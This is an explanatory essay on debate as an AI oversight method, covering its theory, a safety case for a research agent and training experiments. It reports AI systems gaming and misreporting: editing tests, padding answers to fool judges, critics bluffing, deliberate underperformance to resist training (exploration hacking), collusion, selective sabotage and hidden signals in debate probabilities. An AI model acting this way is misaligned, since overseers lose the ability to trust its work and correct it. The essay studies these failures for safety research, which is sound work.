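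The proof has two limitations. Each adjustment uses the right answers, which nobody has the computing power to find, so the procedure, in the paper's words, "cannot be run". The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him. Also, "moderately" is accurate only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts, because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor that grows eightfold with each additional part. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion.

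### Stable and unstable arguments

An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose she offers a correct proof of 1,000 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to follow. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, so each step is 99.9% likely to be right. Alice knows that every step is right, but on any one step she can show only that Bob is off by a tenth of a percentage point, so he can reject a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

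Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if, for any small probability ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If ρ is low, an error in the conclusion requires sizeable errors in the sub-claims.

For example, suppose the claim is that most published studies of a drug support it, and 60 out of 90 do. To overturn the majority, at least 15 of those 60 studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. Bob can make the conclusion false only by giving the supporting studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice can gain a lot by challenging that figure.

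If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one bad study overturns the majority. Bob can spread that error over the 50 studies at 2% each, and ρ is 50. For the 1,000-step proof, ρ is 1,000.

The first half of the theorem applies when Alice can give a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim that could come up. Honesty then earns her at least a certain minimum average reward, however powerful Bob is. The second half needs neither condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computation can limit her average reward to little more than that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice will therefore answer nearly all questions correctly if she settles on the strategy that earns the highest average reward once Bob has adapted to it.

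The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

If Alice knows only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. Under these rules, debate would fail to reward right answers, whereas under the thesis it may reward wrong ones on hard questions. Developers might also notice this failure, because Alice's average reward would fall below a known level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use her average reward to tell whether training had succeeded.

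This reassurance depends on Bob being a good estimator. If training makes him a poor one, a lying Alice can collect rewards from his mistakes, and her average reward will look good. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a model that answers almost every training question correctly and lies on a few can come very close to the best possible reward. That is a serious gap if the model might sabotage one important project in a thousand.

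### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) closed part of that gap. In its protocol, Bob gives no probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one until a person can judge it.

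Their measure of sensitivity, *fractional block sensitivity*, comes from an older part of complexity theory. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Bob gives each block a weight, and the blocks containing any one sub-claim can have a combined weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight he can assign. If 50 out of 99 studies support the conclusion, each of the 50 is a block on its own and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50. If 60 out of 90 support it, every block must contain at least a quarter of the supporting studies, so the total can't exceed 4.

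These numbers equal ρ, and Li and colleagues show that the two always agree. The calculation also gives the odds Bob should use when he picks a sub-claim. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim, and the same holds in every later round. Over d rounds, he therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

Suppose each claim splits into 99 sub-claims and the debate has five rounds. The full argument then has about 9.5 billion end points. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and repeating the debate about 4,700 times catches it with 99% probability. If ρ is 50, the chance for a single debate may be as low as about 1 in 300 million. If every sub-claim has to hold, ρ is 99 and the debate saves no work compared with checking all 9.5 billion end points.

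The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to one particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

It handles exactly the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, according to Li and colleagues. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if the only way to learn what a person would say about a sub-claim is to ask. In that case, finding a lie takes on the order of ρ^d questions, even for a checker who can see the whole tree of sub-claims.

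In the RSA-2048 example, Alice's ten-way split has a sensitivity of 10, so if the limit is 4 she loses without anyone looking for the factor. She could split the range in two each time, which has a sensitivity of only 2, but she would then need about a thousand rounds to get down to single numbers, and the rules fix the number of rounds in advance. The honest proof that the number isn't prime is to run a primality test. Every step of that test also has to hold, but the proof survives because it is short enough for a computer to check in full.

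Li and colleagues note that Bob only has to understand how Alice's sub-claims combine, not determine whether they are true. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent altogether, because they doubt that developers can count on two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who asks questions. The protocols work if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If it would stay the same with 1% of those judgements wrong, the judge needs to check on the order of a hundred of them.

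Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every human judgement, the judge has to check them all. Their protocols also require someone to specify the whole computation in advance, whereas debaters can invent sub-claims as they go. Still, an argument robust enough to be safe in a debate may often be robust enough to check by sampling, without an opponent.

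### An attempt to train models on these rules

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used versions of Meta's Llama model with one, three and eight billion parameters. The task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge.

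Guan and Hou updated the estimator (Bob) in every iteration and the prover (Alice) in every fifth. This fits the theory, which requires Bob to adapt to Alice. They also trained Bob directly on whether the sub-claims were true, which is more help than he gets under the protocol itself.

Neither model learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and did not improve, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's figures were all near 50%, although it had the passage in its prompt. The prover's sub-claims also drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, so the debate never had the structure the theorem assumes. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations and did no better.

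Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not simply a matter of scale. In their view, the rules may make honesty the best strategy without giving ordinary training a way to reach it. Their data are too weak to support that conclusion. The smallest prover trained for at most 100 iterations, with an update every fifth, so it received only about 20 updates. A standard measure of how far it had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, and a prover that has barely changed can't show where the incentives lead. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among the limitations. They also built no test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment provides no evidence about obfuscated arguments.

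The experiment bears on the weakest point of the theory. The proof shows that a well-calibrated Bob exists, but the small models could not learn to be one, even when they were told which sub-claims were true. Larger models might succeed, but nobody has trained them yet, so the main evidence for prover-estimator debate is still theoretical.

### What else a winning argument conveys

Even where the rules work, they guarantee only a correct verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, Holland, Zhu and Xue of Australia's national science agency ask what a debater can still do within those rules. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and Alice can prove it in many ways. She can choose evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, a claim that nobody asked her to defend and that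 Bob has no reason to attack.

Holland and colleagues analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability at each step. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. Alice can therefore raise every probability slightly if some hidden statement is true and lower it slightly if it is false. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge, and her chance of winning barely changes. But the shifts are all in the same direction, so over a long debate anyone who looks for the pattern can tell whether the hidden statement is true.

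When K is 1, the most favourable case for the judge, the theorem allows shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. The information grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift, so with shifts this small Alice would need a debate of several million steps. That is long for a conversation, but not for the computations that doubly-efficient debate is supposed to cover.

A proposed partial remedy lets Bob also object that Alice's figures have leaned the same way over a number of recent rounds, even if no single figure is far enough off to challenge. Looking back over 100 times as many rounds lets him detect a lean one tenth as large, but the judge has to do more work to confirm it.

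The result is about information in a transcript, which doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Holland and colleagues argue that a proof of honest verdicts doesn't rule out training producing a debater with a hidden aim, or a judge noticing or acting on the hint about maintenance. They don't show that any of this would happen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise list information hidden in sub-claims as an unsolved problem, along with systematic errors in human judgement. Stability protects a conclusion from scattered mistakes, but not when people are consistently wrong about the kind of sub-claim on which the debate ends.

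### Where the boundary lies now

The new rules change which questions debate works on and describe the limit more exactly, but debate still fails on some questions. The protocols of 2025 and 2026 quantify Barnes and Christiano's condition that an argument be small or robust. An argument with many rounds is feasible if it is robust at every round, and one in which everything must hold is feasible only if it is short. There must still be an argument that ends in claims a person can judge, and Alice must know the answers along the way, so debate still can't settle a question that rests on an expert hunch nobody can break down.

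How much this matters depends on how many important questions have robust arguments, which nobody has measured. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural because they think people should distrust any argument that rests on many fuzzy human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. This is persuasive for questions like whether a drug works, where the evidence comes from many independent studies. For mathematics, where every step must hold, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write proofs a computer can check, and that debate be kept for the rest.

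Many safety questions fit neither description. The motivating example for doubly-efficient debate was a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. The claim "every clause of this contract is sound" is false if one clause is bad, and "nothing in this code is sabotage" is false if any part of it is. Asking several people about each clause makes the individual judgements more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on every one being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that a programmer supply so many overlapping tests that no single one is crucial. That should work well for ordinary bugs and less well for a fault designed to pass the tests.

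Bob can still win when he can see the bad clause, because he can point to it, as he could in 2018. The proof that no protocol can do better assumes that Bob learns about sub-claims only by asking for human judgements, but a real debater as capable as Alice would often spot a flaw unaided. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit this, but they don't yet know how.

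## The view that debate is worth having even if it stops working at some point

Debate could fail on the hardest questions and still make AI systems safer. Companies will keep training new systems whether or not anyone finds a perfect method, so a method that catches more mistakes for a few more generations of systems may be worth using. On the forum where the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted its safety case sketch, one reader expected debate to keep working until AI systems could do useful research, but not to work on full superintelligence.

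The institute's researchers acknowledge that their argument covers only systems slightly more capable than people. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind hope that debate will keep working as models improve, but their reasons for using it now don't depend on that.

### Fewer mistakes in ordinary training

The DeepMind argument starts from Brown-Cohen and Kenton's forecast that companies will use today's models to judge the training of the next ones. They expect this because nobody can write an automatic check for good prose or open-ended research, and people can't read everything an AI agent does. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but they would not grade the answers.

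A judge's mistake in training does more harm than one bad answer. Suppose a coding agent discovers that it can edit the tests its program has to pass. If the judge misses this, training rewards the agent and makes it more likely to do the same again. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that enough of these rewards would teach the agent that the end justifies the means, and that it would then apply this lesson to unrelated tasks. Researchers call this spread of bad conduct from a narrow setting *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom Kenton and colleagues cite, observed that it can follow from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting errors in how its trainers assign rewards.

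Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually find its weak points. A critic that trains alongside the proposer can adapt, since it can earn reward by exposing new ways the proposer finds to fool the judge. In the mathematics experiment, the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one.

Developers could also hold debates on tasks designed to teach honesty or discourage deception. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would include some, but they don't expect these to provide the main benefit. They think the damage comes from supervision mistakes across all of training, most of which has nothing to do with honesty. An agent rewarded for tampering with tests in thousands of coding tasks may learn more from those tasks than from a separate set of honesty exercises.

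### Why the critic may lie

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a lying critic because they keep only the proposer's first answer. They want the critic to attack that answer as strongly as it can, and its best argument will usually be a real flaw. If the critic invents a flaw and the judge believes it, a good answer loses some reward. That makes training less efficient, but it doesn't reward the proposer for cheating, whereas missing a real flaw would. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call the arrangement conservative because the proposer has to produce an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

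This works only while the critic's lies don't fool the judge too often. If the judge believes every accusation, the proposer's reward no longer depends on whether its answer is right. Accuracy collapsed in early runs for this reason, so the researchers had to limit the length of critiques. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave out the explanation a judge needs to recognise a subtle flaw.

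Their own argument about emergent misalignment raises another difficulty. In the experiment, one model learned both roles, so although the developers throw away the critic's words, they deploy a model that was rewarded for bluffing. If rewards for editing tests can make a model generally unscrupulous, rewards for false accusations might do so too. Training two separate models would avoid this but would take twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues mention that option for a different reason, which is that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. They leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

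### What the thesis would change for DeepMind

If debate fails only on hard questions, much of the benefit that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe could remain. For example, a critic can point to an edited test file, and the judge can look at it. Their alternative to debate is the same judge with no critic, so debate can be an improvement without catching everything.

But once the critic catches the crude tricks, only the tricks it can't expose still earn reward. Nobody knows how much general misalignment a few of these would cause. They might be too rare to matter, or they might teach the model to cheat only when it won't be caught. The model may also later judge the training of its successor, which could then learn to exploit the same blind spots.

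The developer might not notice when debate stops working. On mathematics problems, DeepMind's researchers could see the judge's approval rising while accuracy fell, because they had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues point out that without one, developers cannot tell when reward hacking begins or which version of the model to keep. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest running experiments on smaller models, using a more powerful model in place of the answer key. This would reveal mistakes that the more powerful model can detect, but a company training the most powerful model has no stronger model to check it with.

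The argument also assumes that both debaters are trying to win. Two copies of a misaligned model could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and training them in a way that gives neither an incentive to begin colluding.

### A safety case for a research agent

Buhl and colleagues consider a system that might be working against its developers. They sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

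Their agent does research inside an AI company. A typical question is how a program that operates a computer should store the information it will need later, which might take a person one to three working weeks to investigate. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. Another copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code, and would need its own safety case. Questions that depend on value judgements are excluded.

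*Honest* in the sketch simply means giving correct answers. The company has to defend four claims about the agent.

Anyone relying on debate must first show that the agent plays the debate game about as well as possible, so that neither debater could gain much by playing differently. A critic that has not learned to attack well lets false claims through. The evidence would include a proof that good enough debaters can exist with a feasible amount of compute, and training results that have stopped improving. It would also have to rule out that training has just settled on a mediocre strategy.

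The company must then show that playing well leads to correct answers. It can't check this directly on the questions that matter, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that is far too large to run. This procedure would write out every argument and counterargument and have a judge rule on every branch. The company would need to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and give reasons to think those answers are mostly true.

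For the second part, the company could hold trial debates and compare people's judgements with known answers in mathematics. The judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but their shared biases will not. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, so the honest arguments must also be stable. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to show that they are, and leave the space for that evidence blank.

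The third claim is that the agent will stay honest in use. The company would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions and training it on the results. The last claim is that the remaining mistakes cannot add up to a disaster.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to write one to justify deploying a system they have already built. Buhl and colleagues partly follow the engineers' practice, because their argument depends on debates and training that continue after deployment.

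### Why training has to explore

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that a model tries. If a critic never mentions a certain kind of sabotage, it is never rewarded for mentioning it, so training never teaches it to. A model might hold back deliberately to keep training from changing it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Two copies of such a model could leave each other's sabotage unmentioned while their results levelled off just as they would after successful training.

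This could happen in practice. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform selectively. These models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model isn't missing out on much reward. A critic that doesn't point out a flaw could have earned more reward by doing so. If the company can show that no untried strategy would earn much more, it therefore has evidence that the debaters aren't colluding. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define scheming or detect a model's motives.

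One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't holding back. But Bob could be holding back too, and could keep doing so during the test. Buhl and colleagues have several other ideas, some of which involve studying the model's internals, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

A critic in the forum discussion doubts that a fully general guarantee against exploration hacking is a smaller problem than alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password that people could verify if they saw it, but no realistic amount of trial and error would make the model produce it. A guarantee that covers this case would have to make the model reveal anything it knows that people could verify, and the critic thinks this is most of the difficulty of aligning an AI system. The critic also expects debaters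 to keep improving for as long as anyone trains them, so the company training them would have no clear sign that they were good enough. However, the critic considers it very feasible to deal with some kinds of exploration hacking up to some level of ability, which is all that a case for partial success requires.

### Why the setting has to tolerate errors

The fourth claim restricts the sketch to low-stakes settings, which Christiano defines in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) as those where people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts behaving badly, training can correct it before anything irreversible happens. Retraining would come too late for an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one action.

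In Christiano's formula, ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is how many decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. If the training reward is perfect, the loss compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. A hundred times as many decisions would then cause only ten times as much loss, so the average loss per decision keeps falling.

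Because debate would not give a perfect reward, Buhl and colleagues add another term, ρ × ε × T, where ε is the share of cases in which the trained system makes a mistake. If ρ and k are 1, ε is 0.5%, and we ignore the constants in the formula, then over a million decisions the loss from having to adapt is about 1,000 and the loss from mistakes is about 5,000. Over 100 million decisions, these become 10,000 and 500,000. Training for longer makes the first loss less important but does not help with the second.

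Christiano warned that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. One of the sketch's authors conceded on the forum that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the argument. The agent might, for instance, persuade staff to relax the rules or interfere with its own retraining inside the datacentre. The author described the claim as a stopgap that let the team concentrate on the rest of the argument.

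Buhl and colleagues do not expect the most dangerous systems to meet the low-stakes condition. They hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do research that helps people align the later ones. They also suggest holding debates about an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out, which might extend the method to settings where mistakes are more serious.

### Scattered errors and chosen errors

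An average error rate is a poor measure of the risk from an agent that can choose where to make its errors. Suppose each project takes the agent 1,000 actions, and sabotaging a project takes 20 bad ones. Debate training keeps the error rate at 0.5%, or an average of five bad actions per project. If these errors are scattered at random, about one project in three million will contain 20 or more.

An agent that chooses its errors can do three projects perfectly and take 20 bad actions in the fourth. If each project takes 1,000 actions, its error rate is still 0.5%, but it has sabotaged a quarter of the company's projects. If it sabotaged only one project in a hundred this way, its error rate would be 0.02%, and it would look safer than an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes.

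Buhl and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. Because they can't tell where the judge will make mistakes, they assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They also reset the datacentre so that the agent can't spread a plan over several projects. But an agent with a fixed habit, such as sabotaging only research on detecting deception, doesn't need to send messages between projects. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the agent might coordinate without communicating, since they are all the same system.

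Retraining would remove such a habit if the debates caught the bad actions. The habit can therefore persist only where debate fails, which is on hard questions if the thesis is right.

The same distinction limits the extra check on the finished paper. The company would hold several debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper has a 30% chance of passing each debate, and the results are independent, it will pass ten in a row about six times in a million. But if neither debater can locate the paper's flaw, and the rules let arguments with such flaws stand, it will pass every debate, however many the company holds.

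Even an agent that isn't plotting anything can make errors in the worst places. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when an agent is trained on human approval, its remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Three of the sketch's four authors also worked on this paper. They add that agents with the same weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes, so 50 papers that agree may provide little more evidence than one. The company could then combine research that looks sound and confidently reach the wrong conclusion that its next system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can prevent this, because those forms offer no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

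### Which claim fails, and whether anyone would notice

If debate fails only on hard questions, the sketch's second claim fails on those questions, because playing well no longer means answering correctly. The first and third claims could still look sound, because the debaters would have stopped improving and the debates held during use would still show a low error rate. Those debates would miss the same flaws as the debates in training.

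The fourth claim would then rest on an error rate that is too low. Suppose the company measures an error rate of 0.5% on questions with answer keys, but 100 of the 1,000 actions in a project depend on questions so hard that debate does no better than a coin toss. The company would expect five bad actions in the whole project, but the agent would take about 50 among those 100 and four or five among the rest, which is well over the 20 needed for sabotage.

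Agents already do some research of the kind the sketch describes, on problems where this gap is less of a worry. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 improved other models' scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving their general ability. The researchers chose failures such as deception and flattery partly because public benchmarks exist for them. The agents can use these benchmarks to check whether each fix worked, so they don't need a debate. Debate would have to prove useful on research that no benchmark can check.

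The company would be better off if debate failed visibly. Buhl and colleagues expect that prover-estimator debate would fail this way, returning no answer when the honest argument is unstable.

Human judgement may also fail on some questions, and people would need to know which. In the forum discussion, one participant objected that people can see a formal theory in philosophy go wrong on some questions without being able to say exactly where it is right. A member of the institute's team replied with a comparison to Newtonian physics. Before anyone had a better theory, physicists could know the speeds and distances at which they had tested Newton's. Similarly, debaters might be able to persuade a judge that a question falls outside the range where human judgement is reliable, even if they can't get the judge to the right answer. People would not be able to use everything the AI knew, but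 that might be acceptable if they could manage without the best possible answers. The participant answered that decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, is far more confusing than this comparison suggests. The original objection still holds, because testing the range in which human judgement is reliable requires some other way of finding the right answers.

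## Does training by debate make answers truer or only more convincing?

Training by debate rewards a system for winning, and a system can win because it is right or because it has learned what the judge finds convincing. If the questions have an answer key, researchers can tell which happened by measuring how often the proposer is right (answer accuracy), how often the verdict agrees with the key (judge accuracy) and how honest the critic is. In the 2026 experiments, these three measures often moved in different directions.

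Earlier work mostly measured the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested judges on questions about a short story the judges couldn't see. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points when they trained models to debate, but did not rise when they trained models to persuade without an opponent. The newer experiments let the proposer choose its own answer, so they can also show whether debate changes the answer a model chooses.

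### Training against a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The model was slightly worse than the judge at solving the competition problems at first but soon overtook it, so a weaker system was supervising a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers kept half of the problems out of training to measure the results.

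In the runs without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, while answer accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The model had started to include text aimed at the judge that did nothing to solve the problem. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

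One of the problems shows what the judge was missing. During the day, a boss puts nine letters, numbered 1 to 9, on top of a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The model assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the ways that some of the first seven letters could still be on the pile and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. Counting these cases as well gives 704. The model then wrote many assurances that its solution was correct, and the judge went through the same steps and accepted it.

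Other researchers have seen the same pattern on easier problems. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics with a small language model as its judge. The judge's scores climbed steeply, but answer accuracy peaked early, even though the judge could see the right answer to every problem. Two kinds of penalty on the training process prevented the worst of this, and they need fewer resources than debate because neither involves an opponent. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better than its alternatives as models improve, but they did not compare it with these penalties.

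### What the critic changed

To test whether a critic helps the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts track the answer key on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose it over accuracy because judges of very different usefulness can have similar accuracy. If 75 out of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate, although its verdicts are worthless. A judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is much more useful, but only 80% accurate. The first judge's coefficient is 0, and the second's is about 0.54.

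By this measure, the judge steadily became less reliable without a critic but stayed reliable for much longer with one. The proposer's answers also improved. At its best, the debate-trained model got 74.7% of the held-out problems right, compared with 72.6% for the model trained without a critic. A model trained on the answer key reached 77.3%.

Training by debate raised accuracy by 2.11 percentage points, and training on the answer key raised it by 4.67. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, which is 2.11 divided by 4.67. In a set of 1,000 problems, debate would give about 21 more right answers and the answer key about 47 more.

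The percentage is less certain than it looks because the researchers trained on the answer key only once, compared with three training runs without a critic and four with debate. If the true figure for the answer-key run were 75.85%, the lower end of their 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. They also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak without a critic, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

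Kenton and colleagues consider the height of the peak less important than debate staying near it. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell where the peak is and may train well past it. The model without a critic would get worse with the extra training, while the debate model would lose little. So the benefit in practice could be much larger than two percentage points.

Debate took longer to peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer to solve problems. They don't know why accuracy then levelled off below that achieved with the answer key.

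### What the critic learned

In most of the debate runs, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward. In another run, the critic was instructed to make the strongest case it could against every solution, and it ended up behaving the same way as the "Honest Broker" critic.

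Many of the critic's objections were still sound. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It gave a value that no three positive numbers can produce, because it treated a condition for a curve to have turning points as the condition for an equation to have three solutions. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one solution at that point, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. When the critic couldn't find a mistake, it complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording, which won it occasional votes but rarely a majority.

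This balance depended on the word limit. Without one, the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all led to similar accuracy, but at 150 the critic became more aggressive and could sometimes dominate. The finding that debate reduces reward hacking therefore applies to debate with short critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will produce judge hacking by default, unless something restrains the players.

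The scoring made the critic's job harder than it is in the theory of debate. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so pointing out a faulty step doesn't prove the answer wrong. The judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. A proof would be a fairer test of this part of the theory, because one bad step is enough to lose.

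Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and it often swayed the judge. Even so, answers were better with a critic than without one, and better still when the proposer could reply. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no reply. Adding a reply had not helped when the judge was normal. The replies weren't especially honest either, since the proposer used them to attack the critic in increasingly emphatic terms.

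In other runs, the researchers told the proposer to deceive the judge with a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes gave itself away by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. It soon learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and its peak accuracy was close to normal. This happened without a critic too, although answers again stayed more accurate with one. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge ruled less accurately, but the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

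These runs show that the reward can override an instruction. They are weaker evidence about a model that has acquired a deceptive aim through its own training, which is why Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. Such a model might value the deception more than the reward, or solve problems honestly until it had a chance to deceive.

The critic's dishonesty might not matter if the critic could convey the truth when rewarded for it. To test this, Kenton and colleagues stopped training the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly identifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for getting the judge to decide correctly, which meant defending good solutions as well as attacking bad ones. The critic improved only slowly at this, perhaps because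 the judge's decisions were too inconsistent to learn from or because the judge changed them too rarely.

The two sets of rewards aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that knowing the right verdict was not the main obstacle. This problem differs from an obfuscated argument, because the model could learn to recognise wrong answers and still have trouble persuading a judge only somewhat weaker than itself, on mathematics the judge could often do alone.

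### When the judge gets worse and the answers get better

A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, found that debate training made judge hacking worse. The debaters were copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They debated the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The critic attacked the solution once in the short version, while the longer version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

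The proposer's answers improved during training. With the Llama judge, debate did better than consultancy but worse than training on the answer key. But in the longer debates, the judge's agreement with the key dropped sharply after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong, emotional language. In the longer debates, it also agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

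The comparison between methods comes from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy. The evidence for the judge's decline is more convincing, because the transcripts show how it happened and a similar but slower decline occurred when another copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge.

A proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects a lot of correct work, because the training method compared eight attempts at the same question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the critic lowers every score by the same amount, the same attempts are still reinforced. The proposer learns from how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones.

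An invented example shows how little this has to do with judge accuracy. Suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right, and compare three judges:

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Judge accuracy | Advantage of being right | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 84% | 50 points | 80% |
| Swayed by a harsh critic | 40% | 5% | 51% | 35 points | 33% |
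| Fooled by the proposer | 98% | 95% | 79% | 3 points | 97% |

The judge swayed by the critic is barely more accurate than a coin toss, but a right answer is still eight times as likely to win as a wrong one. The judge fooled by the proposer is right 79% of the time because most of the answers are right anyway, but it gives the proposer almost no incentive to solve the problem. If persuasive wrong answers win more often than plain right ones, training makes the answers worse.

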